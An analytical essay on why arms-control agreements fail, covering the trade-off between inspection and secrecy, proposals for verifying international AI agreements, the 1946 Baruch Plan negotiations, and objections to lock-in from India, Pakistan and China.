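They chose these three settings because the periods, weapons and kinds of state varied widely, and they found that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each. It is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. But three famous arms races are not a random sample, so they can't show how often the trade-off prevents agreement elsewhere. The Soviet evidence is also thin. Few internal discussions are available, and a government with other reasons to refuse inspectors can always say it fears spies. By 1986 Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspection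 largely to hide waste and disorganisation.

According to Coe and Vaynman, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of global arming in the past two centuries, measured by military spending adjusted for inflation. The figure shows how much was at stake in the three settings, but not how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented if inspectors had looked only at the weapons.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

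Vaynman has since worked with Tristan Volpe on why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which they call distinguishability, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

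*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with missiles and biotechnology. Missile silos are big, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, although Daley attributes this partly to ordinary political disputes. Nuclear power falls between the two. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but the plant stands apart from the rest of the economy, so they learn little about anything else.

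The worst combination for arms control is a technology that is everywhere and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", and space technology entered it in the 1970s. By then satellites served both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time.

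In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone. Inspectors could expose a company's algorithms and training data, and how a state deploys its systems, revealing both industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies, rather than controls on AI in general. The cartel would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. This might make AI weapons easier to limit, but it wouldn't slow frontier AI, which companies develop largely for civilian customers.

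*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for superintelligence. It argues that developing superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI work, and that no economy can depend on a system nobody has built. The first point is weaker than the second, because work that might lead to superintelligence is hard to separate from ordinary business. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is a commercial product that also writes most of the code the company adds to its own software.

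Compute is easier to see than algorithms because a large cluster of chips needs power, cooling and networking. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size. But the cluster used for training may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its training. Even totals alone, if reported often enough, might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the figures until it had better AI to analyse them.

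Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A state that worries about leaks hands over less information, which leaves its rival with more doubts. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which worries the first state even more.

Inspection is riskier still if it could expose a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes confining the weights to a few secure, monitored locations as the most promising way for monitors to track everything a particular model is used for. A developer would then have to be confident that nobody could use the monitoring to copy the weights.

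### Narrower checks

Inspection is still possible, because a deal requires only enough transparency to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman point to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might not have been able to safely accept a deal with perfect transparency.

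Better instruments can limit what inspectors see. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman describes information barriers, which hide sensitive measurements from the inspector, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Such tools reassure the inspected state only if it can check that they collect nothing else, and the inspecting state may have to reveal how its equipment works to prove this. Sharper sensors can make agreement harder, because they pick up more information of every kind.

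Researchers are designing similar checks for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to verify large-scale development and use while protecting corporate and state secrets, and counts any access beyond what the agreed rules require as a leak. According to an article in Lawfare, confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, is probably enough to start with. Recent Nvidia chips support it, and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted the approach. But the company in that pilot was cooperating with an institute it had no reason to fear. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which doesn't show that the methods would work against a hostile state.

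Some of the harder checks may need new chips, or tamper-proof enclosures for existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore says that interviews and whistleblowers will probably be critical if governments need verification soon. These methods need no new technology, but they too could reveal secrets, since a researcher who knows whether a laboratory is cheating probably also knows how it trains its models.

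Narrow checks also work best at sites that a state has declared. Monitoring a chip can show how it has been used without revealing much else, but it can't rule out an undeclared data centre elsewhere. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have the coalition search for undeclared chips, and such a search may lead inspectors to the places a government most wants to protect, as happened in Iraq.

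In principle, a neutral inspectorate would avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether each side was complying. But both sides would have to trust it to expose cheating and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives states a reason to doubt that the rest would stay secret.

Governments can also change their minds about what they need to hide. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, give the example of the Soviet leadership in the mid-1980s. Its view of how much military secrecy it needed changed, which helped make intrusive inspection acceptable.

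In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Vaynman's broader political explanation is that agreements become more likely when a new leader or public unrest makes a country harder to predict. A state that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to accept inspection. If it comes to think that cheating and compliance are about equally likely, the possible gains may justify an agreement with intensive monitoring. States that had relied on an informal understanding respond to the same uncertainty by writing the understanding down and adding light monitoring.

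On this account, two rivals may refuse inspectors one year and accept them a few years later, even though their weapons and secrets haven't changed. The change in politics makes the risk of exposure worth running but doesn't remove it. In February 1988, two months after the United States signed the INF Treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev's government, American officials were discussing the next agreement. Secretary of State George Shultz told them they would still have to weigh the inspections they required against the effect on their own security.

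## The view that a freeze keeps the weaker state behind: the Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

A state that could safely admit inspectors may still refuse an agreement because it dislikes the terms. A treaty can usually be written in many ways, and two rivals that would both gain from any of several versions can disagree about which to sign. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in almost every attempt at cooperation, states therefore have to bargain over the terms and then enforce them. The prisoner's dilemma describes only the enforcement problem, though scholars had often used it to model bargaining too.

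### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

A treaty that both sides expect to last is easier to enforce, but its terms also matter more. Suppose one version would leave a state worse off than another by 0.2 in every round. With δ again as the weight of the next round, the difference comes to

0.2 + 0.2δ + 0.2δ² + … = 0.2/(1 − δ).

This is 0.4 if the state values the next round half as much as the present one, and 2 if it values the next round nine-tenths as much. So the same patience that would keep the state from cheating also makes the better version worth five times as much to it.

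A state that holds out for the better treaty has to race in the meantime. Suppose racing is worth 2 a round to the state, the worse treaty 2.8 and the better one 3. Signing the worse treaty now is worth 2.8/(1 − δ) in total. A state that holds out for *n* rounds and then gets its way receives 2 a round while it waits and 3 a round afterwards, which is worth (2 + δⁿ)/(1 − δ) in total. Holding out is therefore better if δⁿ is more than 0.8. When δ is 0.5, waiting even one round is worse than signing now. Holding out is still better with a wait of up to two rounds when δ is 0.9, and up to 22 rounds when δ is 0.99.

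Its rival can make the same calculation, so both may hold out. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which each side endures the harm of having no agreement in the hope that the other will concede first. In one of his examples, the better terms are worth 20 per cent more than the worse ones, and governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. By the same formula, governments that discounted the future by only 1 per cent a year would take ten years on average. The side that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer, which helps it get the terms it wants.

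The model allows only two possible treaties. If negotiators can also choose a compromise between them, and each knows what the other would accept, they may settle at once. Fearon points out that long standoffs can still occur when neither side knows the other's limits, because holding out is a way to prove that one can tolerate delay.

Fearon sees the early Cold War arms race as a standoff of this kind. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew the race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to back down first. Matthew Evangelista, whose work Fearon discusses, thinks most American officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached,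 which would mean there was nothing to bargain over.

A state may also refuse terms because it fears what its rival will do with the advantage they give it. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem, since the rival can't bind itself not to use its greater strength to make threats later. A slightly better share of the benefits won't reassure a state that expects such threats. In 1946 the Soviet Union had reason to worry about both the terms of a permanent settlement and its own weakness while the settlement was coming into force.

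### The American plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating them and keeping atomic energy for peaceful uses. American officials set out their first detailed scheme in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was one of its expert consultants.

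The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and other raw materials for bombs and run every mine, refinery and plant that had a military use. Governments could still operate power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it unusable in weapons. Scientists then believed that denaturing could do this, but it cannot.

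Giving the Authority a monopoly on running dangerous plants would make cheating easier to recognise. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for, as they would if governments could run their own.

The consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants among several countries, so that each side would be left with some if the system collapsed. This was a serious answer to the fear of lock-in, but it applied only once the Authority was running. Until then the United States would keep its bombs and continue its atomic work, and would release what it knew in at least four steps. The first would cover only what other governments needed to judge whether the proposals were workable.

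President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no government should be able to protect them with a veto. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto such penalties in the Security Council.

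Baruch defended this by arguing that there would be little time to debate a response. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. But once the basic knowledge had spread and the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also changed the plan in ways that favoured business and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe report that private companies would keep much of the mining and refining, and that a survey of Soviet resources would come first. The United States would stop making bombs only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into operation and set the penalties. It would then dispose of its existing bombs "pursuant to the terms of the treaty" and give the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

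In private, American officials were less definite about the last step. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion between Baruch's delegation and senior officers on 22 August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, and thought it might be dangerous that the public believed it had. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the stages to take at least five years, even if they overlapped. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, admitted that it had not decided whether there should be any bombs anywhere in the world.

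### The Soviet proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft that reversed the order. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the draft would require governments to outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months punishing violations severely. Two committees would meanwhile study how to exchange scientific information and prevent harmful uses. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

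The Soviet draft did not provide for inspectors. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private committee meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He denied that violators would face only their own national courts, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) described such sanctions as a remote prospect.

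The Soviet position moved somewhat toward accepting inspection in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned in October that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, because the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving control out. Stalin approved two days later. The inspectors would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

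### Who would have given up what first

Neither government specified every step, but the order of the main steps was clear. If the process had broken down partway, the two countries would have been in roughly these positions.

| Last step completed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **American order: survey of raw materials** | Bombs, bomb factories and information about Soviet uranium | No bomb, and its uranium deposits disclosed |
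| **American order: Authority controls dangerous plants** | Bombs, and plants on its soil that it could seize back | No bomb or national programme, and perhaps an Authority plant on its soil |
| **American order: bombs disposed of** | No bombs, but people who had built them | No bomb, but a share in the Authority's knowledge and perhaps a plant |
| **Soviet order: bombs banned and destroyed** | No bombs, but factories and people who could replace them | No bomb, but a programme that nobody inspected |
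| **Soviet order: international control begins** | The same, with inspectors in both countries | The same, with a veto over any punishment |

The situation in the second row was the most dangerous for the Soviet Union, which would have put its own programme under international control while the United States still had bombs. The United States might also have kept making bombs, for years by Groves's estimate, because Baruch promised to stop only once the control system was working. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, so a plan meant to stop an arms race could have held the Soviet Union in place while the United States moved further ahead.

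The early steps would also have been harder for the Soviet Union to reverse than for the United States. The Soviet Union could have expelled the surveyors, but they would already have known where its uranium was. The United States would have given up so little by then that it could have left the plan losing almost nothing, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

Much depended on who decided when one stage was complete and the next could begin. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the principles before the Commission that December left this decision to the Commission itself, where the Soviet Union could count on little support. American officers had wanted more protection for the United States. At the August meeting, Kenney suggested letting the UN's Military Staff Committee decide. It reported to the Security Council, so this would keep the veto, which he saw as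 an advantage. Ferdinand Eberstadt, of Baruch's delegation, thought this a very good idea for at least some conditions. Meanwhile, Baruch was publicly asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment.

The sequence the Soviet Union proposed would have exposed the United States in turn. The United States had rapidly sent its wartime army home, and its officials feared the Soviet troops still in Europe. OSTI's *International Control* explains that they regarded the atomic bomb as their deterrent and would not give it up without adequate controls. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, the Soviet Union could have continued its own programme in secret and vetoed any response by the Security Council.

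Moscow would have been taking a risk too. Without inspectors, it would have had to rely on its spies to learn whether the Americans had really destroyed every bomb. And since the Americans would have kept their factories and experience, destroying the bombs first, as the Soviets proposed, would have narrowed the American lead without ending it.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto ensured that nothing came of it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks through two more reports. In the last of these, from May 1948, the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. The talks were over by the end of 1949.

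Both countries had continued their bomb programmes throughout. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officials and military planners. If the treaty had come into force on the day of the vote, and Groves was right that its stages needed at least five years, they would have lasted until the end of 1951 or later. By refusing, the Soviet Union got its own bomb more than two years before the United States would have had to finish giving up its bombs.

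That comparison leaves out the arms race that followed, which had produced more than 10,000 nuclear warheads worldwide by 1959. But the comparison does show why the Soviet government could find holding out attractive. It could end the American monopoly by building its own bomb, without accepting American terms, and each year of work brought it closer.

### Why the talks failed

Soviet leaders said they objected to a permanent American monopoly. On 29 October 1946 Molotov told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving it, and warned that other countries might answer American atomic bombs with their own. The Soviet government wanted to embarrass the United States, so this public speech is weak evidence of what Molotov privately believed. Still, the objection was sound. The American officers at the August meeting wanted to keep the bombs until the Soviet Union had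 proved its good faith at every stage, and some hoped to keep them longer. Soviet policy was also consistent. In November 1948 Moscow instructed its delegates that quotas for atomic production would be useless unless governments also banned the weapons.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, so the plan's terms can't explain that decision. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. Such a late recollection proves little by itself, but nothing in the cables the Wilson Center published contradicts it. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly,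 and a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan helped them do so.

Fear of the monopoly and Stalin's determination to build a bomb are compatible explanations, though historians sometimes present them as separate. The programme began in the month Hiroshima was bombed, when the monopoly became plain to everyone. A leader who feared the monopoly had good reason to build a bomb, and then had less reason to accept a treaty that would stop the work before it succeeded.

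The evidence about secrecy is harder to interpret. The Soviet government resisted foreign inspectors, whom it suspected of spying. Yet Stalin approved inspection bodies in a single short exchange of cables, which would be surprising if secrecy had been the main obstacle, but less so if he never expected to admit inspectors. The proposal carried no risk, because the United States would not accept the Soviet order of steps or the veto, so it doesn't show how much inspection Stalin would have tolerated under a treaty he wanted.

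American sincerity is also in doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control, and that both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. The August notes support part of this. Hancock said the delegation had no intention of compromising on its basic principles, and Baruch was interested in another plan only if it was stronger. Groves wanted the talks to look patient and fair whether or not the Russians would accept, so that the public and American scientists would support whatever the government did next.

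The same notes also show officials working on problems that would arise only if the treaty came into force: who should hold the bombs during the transition, how to punish a violator if nobody had bombs, and where to put the plants. Turner was even willing to open all American industrial plants to inspectors if other countries did the same. The delegation therefore seems to have meant its terms seriously, but to have preferred no agreement to different terms. Groves said as much when he remarked that if the plan failed in the Security Council, the alternative was "nothing at all".

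Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. There is good evidence that Stalin's programme began before the plan, and that the United States would not commit to giving up its bombs early. There is much less evidence about what Stalin might have accepted, because historians have far fewer Soviet records than American ones.

### Could a different order have worked?

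American officials knew of other ways to arrange the transition. In December 1945 the State Department had shown the Soviet Union a plan that allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. At the August meeting, Eberstadt suggested that the bombs might pass from American trusteeship to a United Nations force before being destroyed. General Cabell raised the idea of distributing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone. Others objected that a great power could veto reassembly, and that a disassembled bomb could not be used immediately in response to an attack.

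The United States could have made a simpler concession by agreeing to stop making bombs as soon as the treaty came into force. It would have kept its small stockpile as insurance while inspectors and surveyors began work, but its lead would not have grown. Nobody at the August meeting seems to have proposed this. Hancock worried that the American public might turn against further production, and asked how to prevent that.

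Baruch could also have given way on the veto without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it had almost no strategic value, since the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Acheson insisted that autumn on a clear distinction between inspection and enforcement. Inspectors could raise the alarm even if the Security Council was unable to act. According to the principles before the Commission in December, a grave violation might give other countries the right to defend themselves. They would not need the Council's permission to do so.

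These changes would have met the strongest Soviet objections to the transition, but each government would still have had to accept something it had so far refused. Senators Connally and Vandenberg insisted that the United States proceed by stages, and the Senate had to approve any treaty. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and stop a programme that was three years from success, and it would have had no bomb of its own if the treaty collapsed.

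If Gromyko was right about Stalin, no order of steps would have worked, because Stalin preferred having the bomb to any treaty. That seems the more likely reading, given how early the Soviet programme began and how little the Soviet leaders did to find a compromise. It remains uncertain because the United States never offered to stop production first, so Stalin never had to choose between his own programme and a treaty that limited both countries from the start.

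## The same objection from India, Pakistan and China

The Soviet Union responded to the Baruch Plan by building its own bomb, which made it one of the states with a lead to protect. In the 1960s it helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to sign, saying the treaty favoured the states already ahead.

### India and the treaty with a date in it

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met this definition, as did China, which had first tested a device just over two years before the cutoff. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

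Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and must let international inspectors check their peaceful nuclear work. The five nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else get the weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They have no deadline for this and no duty to admit inspectors. Every member has a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Amendments need the approval of all five powers, so each can veto a change to its own status. Members had to decide the treaty's future after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

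That October, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told the UN General Assembly that India and other developing countries had expected states without nuclear weapons not to seek them, and states with them not to improve them or build more. "This balance was never honoured", he said, in a speech Ghose quotes in *Negotiating the CTBT*.

After India tested more weapons in May 1998, Singh (1998), an adviser to its prime minister, gave the complaint its best-known name in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh argued that most of the world already lived under somebody's nuclear protection. NATO and its partners covered the area from Vancouver to Vladivostok, the United States also covered Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. If deterrence worked in the West, Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in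 India?"

The charge of apartheid describes the treaty accurately, since no state can earn a status that depends on a past date, and the states that hold it can block any change. But it explains India's bomb less well. Singh begins with China's attack on India in 1962 and its first nuclear test two years later, after which, in his account, no responsible Indian leader could rule out doing the same. India asked other powers for security guarantees and got none. This security complaint is narrower than the charge of apartheid but stronger, because the treaty would have left India without nuclear weapons beside a nuclear power it had recently fought. India refused to sign in 1968, when the treaty was due to last only 25 years, so the permanent extension added to an objection India already had.

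### India and the test ban

India had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954. But in June 1996, when negotiators in Geneva had nearly finished a treaty banning all test explosions, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, rejected the draft. According to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996), Ghose said the draft seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament.

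Iran's delegate explained at the same session that the draft would still let nuclear powers improve their weapons with computer simulations and "subcritical" tests, which stop short of a chain reaction. These methods are most useful to a state that can compare the results with many real explosions. By Singh's count, the recognised powers had carried out more than 2,000, and India had carried out one. A ban would have preserved the recognised powers' lead in knowledge while requiring them to give up little.

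India also objected to the rule that the treaty could enter into force only after 44 named countries, including India, had joined. Gujral (1996), then foreign minister, told the Indian parliament in *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that negotiators had introduced this rule on 28 June. India had already announced that it would not sign, and two days earlier it had withdrawn its stations from the treaty's monitoring network. The rule therefore can't explain India's refusal to sign, but it helps explain why India later blocked the text in Geneva instead of just staying out. Gujral said negotiators failed to agree because the nuclear powers wanted to keep their "nuclear hegemony".

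RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. In June, Ghose had told the conference that India could not accept restraints on its capability while other countries refused to eliminate their weapons. The two governments agreed that India wanted to keep its nuclear option but disagreed about whether it had a good reason.

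Gujral acknowledged that many countries with close ties to India had taken the other side. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where India could not block it alone. The Assembly approved it on 10 September. At a press conference the next day, Indian diplomats said they still wanted a comprehensive ban and the phased elimination of nuclear weapons by a fixed date (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996).

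India's conduct after its 1998 tests casts doubt on how much a date for disarmament mattered to it. It announced a moratorium on further tests, and Singh wrote that it now met the basic obligation of the test ban and that only its signature was missing. India has never signed. Nobody had agreed to a timetable for disarmament in the meantime, and the change was that India had results from five more explosions.

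This fits the fear of lock-in, because a follower should mind a freeze less after narrowing the gap. It also fits Ledogar's view that India wanted the bomb whatever the terms. A participant in a discussion published as Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* said of the Geneva talks that "we had no intention of going along with CTBT". Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a strong public desire for international recognition. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian argued that the threat to India had been falling, and that the talk of apartheid had nothing to do with the decision. The terms were unequal, but there is little sign that India would have given up testing for any terms the nuclear powers might have offered.

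### Pakistan and the material a halt would leave behind

By 1998 India was also willing to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear explosives need. But Pakistan later objected. The talks would take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts by consensus, so a single member can block them. In 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work centred on the ban, but Pakistan has since refused to let negotiations start on that basis.

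In February 2010, Pakistan told the Conference that it could not accept a treaty that froze the imbalance between its stocks and India's (UN Geneva, 2010). Four years later its ambassador, Zamir Akram, said that such a treaty would "confront Pakistan's security with a permanent disadvantage" (quoted in IPFM, *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT*, 2014). He added that other countries had made the imbalance worse in 2008 by exempting India, but not Pakistan, from long-standing restrictions on nuclear trade.

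Pakistan also argues that the ban would not require its main supporters to give anything up. Its *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) says they have "stockpiled thousands of tons" of material and no longer need to make more. That figure is exaggerated, since *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from IPFM, an international panel of independent experts, puts the world total at about 1,810 tonnes, of which about 1,240 are in weapons or available for them. But Pakistan's broader argument is sound, because all five recognised nuclear powers had stopped making material for weapons by 2010, while India and Pakistan are still producing it.

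Whether a halt would lock in an Indian advantage depends on which material is counted. The estimates below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The warhead figures are for January 2026, and the stocks, in tonnes, are for the start of 2025.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| **Warheads** | 190 | 170 |
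| **Plutonium for weapons** | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| **Highly enriched uranium for weapons** | none | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| **Uranium enriched to about 30%, for naval reactors** | 6.1 ± 2.4 | none |
| **Power-reactor plutonium outside international safeguards** | 11 ± 6 | none |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as its measure of one weapon. By that rough measure, India's weapons plutonium would make about 90 bombs. Pakistan's would make about 75, and its uranium, if enriched to 90 per cent, about 200 more. India's 190 warheads suggest that real weapons can use less. Still, if only the material set aside for weapons counts, a halt would leave Pakistan ahead.

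India's power-reactor plutonium reverses this. Eleven tonnes would make nearly 1,400 bombs by the same yardstick, and even the low estimate of 5 tonnes would make more than 600. Weapon designers prefer purer plutonium, but this kind works even in a simple bomb. India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors, so IPFM doesn't count it as directly available for weapons. A treaty that banned only future production would still let India use this plutonium in weapons, while Pakistan could not produce more material to match it. That explains why a Pakistani official quoted by the newspaper Dawn wanted India's whole nuclear power programme under safeguards before Pakistan would agree to a ban.

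In a 2015 paper, Pakistan proposed its own terms for a treaty, which would leave the material inside warheads alone, require balanced cuts in military reserves not yet put into weapons, and place civilian stocks under inspection. The treaty would run for a limited period, and members could renew it only by consensus, which would keep any disadvantage from becoming permanent. Pakistan also asked for inspection of the entire nuclear fuel cycle. As with Molotov's offer of inspectors in 1946, Pakistan risked little by making the proposal, because other governments were unlikely to accept the whole package. Still, Pakistan did identify the stocks that worry it and a way to deal with them.

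The delay has also been useful to Pakistan. In 1999 American intelligence expected it to have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates that it now has about 170, along with four reactors making plutonium and a growing capacity to enrich uranium. But the total has not changed since 2023, and India has kept building too. In 2010 Pakistan warned that India was aiming for 400 weapons, and India still has fewer than half that number.

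Dawn reported that Akram denied Pakistan alone was to blame for the deadlock, noting that the Conference had not agreed to negotiate on disarmament or on guarantees for states without nuclear weapons either. In 2025 Pakistan still opposed a ban without cuts in existing stocks, telling a General Assembly committee that it would "perpetuate asymmetries" and was a non-starter.

### China and limits for three

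China has been on both sides of this argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date gave it a privileged status, and Singh says China insisted on the test-ban rule that India found coercive. But China argues as the weaker party when it deals with the United States and Russia.

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. Russia suspended its participation but later offered to extend the treaty for a year. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* urged Washington to accept, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Kristensen and Korda point out that the expiry also ended the official declarations from which outsiders learned how many weapons the two countries had deployed.

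President Trump has since sought an agreement that includes China. In October 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said it was unfair and unreasonable to expect China to join disarmament talks on the same footing as the United States and Russia, and that the United States should take the lead in disarming. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) reports her statement along with SIPRI's January totals of about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. The American and Russian totals each include more than 1,000 retired warheads.

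Mao's complaint, as reported, was about fairness. She did not say that a treaty would keep China permanently behind. Whether it did would depend on the terms. A freeze at present numbers or a treaty halving every arsenal would preserve an American advantage of about eight to one. A common ceiling of 1,000 warheads would let China build 380 more while the United States gave up over 4,000. The Quincy Institute recommends talks on equal caps for particular warheads and delivery systems. A state that feared only lock-in would have reason to explore equal caps.

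China's build-up also weakens its claim that its arsenal is too small for it to take part. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. They expect its stockpile to keep growing over the next decade but to remain much smaller than theirs. China may want a larger arsenal before it accepts any ceiling, just as India wanted its test results first.

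Beijing has accepted some contact. In November Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026) reported that China, the United States and Russia would soon hold their first three-way meeting. The subject is reducing nuclear risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and China can discuss that without accepting a limit on how many nuclear weapons it has.

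### What limits can do for the weaker side

A weaker state can also lose by refusing limits, because its rival stays free to build more. India's plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel are designed to handle a combined 350 tonnes of fuel a year. Pakistan has one plant that can handle 20 to 40 tonnes and is starting up another designed for 50 to 100. Such plants often run far below capacity, but if neither country stops, India could extract more plutonium than Pakistan and widen its lead. A ban that also covered India's civilian plutonium would protect Pakistan from this.

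China faces a similar risk. The Quincy Institute describes a $1.7 trillion American nuclear modernisation programme and proposals to triple the number of weapons the United States deploys. Without a treaty, China's own build-up may help the supporters of those proposals.

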